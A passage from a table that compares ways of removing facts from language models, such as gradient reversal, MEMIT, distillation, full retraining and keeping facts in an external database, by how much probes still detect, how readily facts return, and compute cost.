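| Gradient reversal (RLCP) | One probe result at chance, at one layer, for 15 facts | No published test | About 200 updates of a small model |
| MEMIT and LAW | After MEMIT, a probe still scored 100% in a tiny model; others have reversed MEMIT edits | No test in the studies above | Hours for 10,000 facts |
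| Training the fact-lookup layers | Probes read the true answer less than after other edits | About 20%, against up to 63% after causal tracing | About 50 updates, plus finding the layers |
| Distillation into a new or partly reset network | Whatever the teacher's outputs still reveal | For broad abilities, nearly as slowly as in a model that never had them; no test on single facts | 60–80% of retraining at the strongest partial reset |
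| Retraining without the data | Whatever the remaining data imply | This is the yardstick | A full training run, plus filtering |
| Keeping facts in a database | Nothing in the weights, if no training text contained or implied them | Nothing to bring back | A search and a longer prompt for every question |
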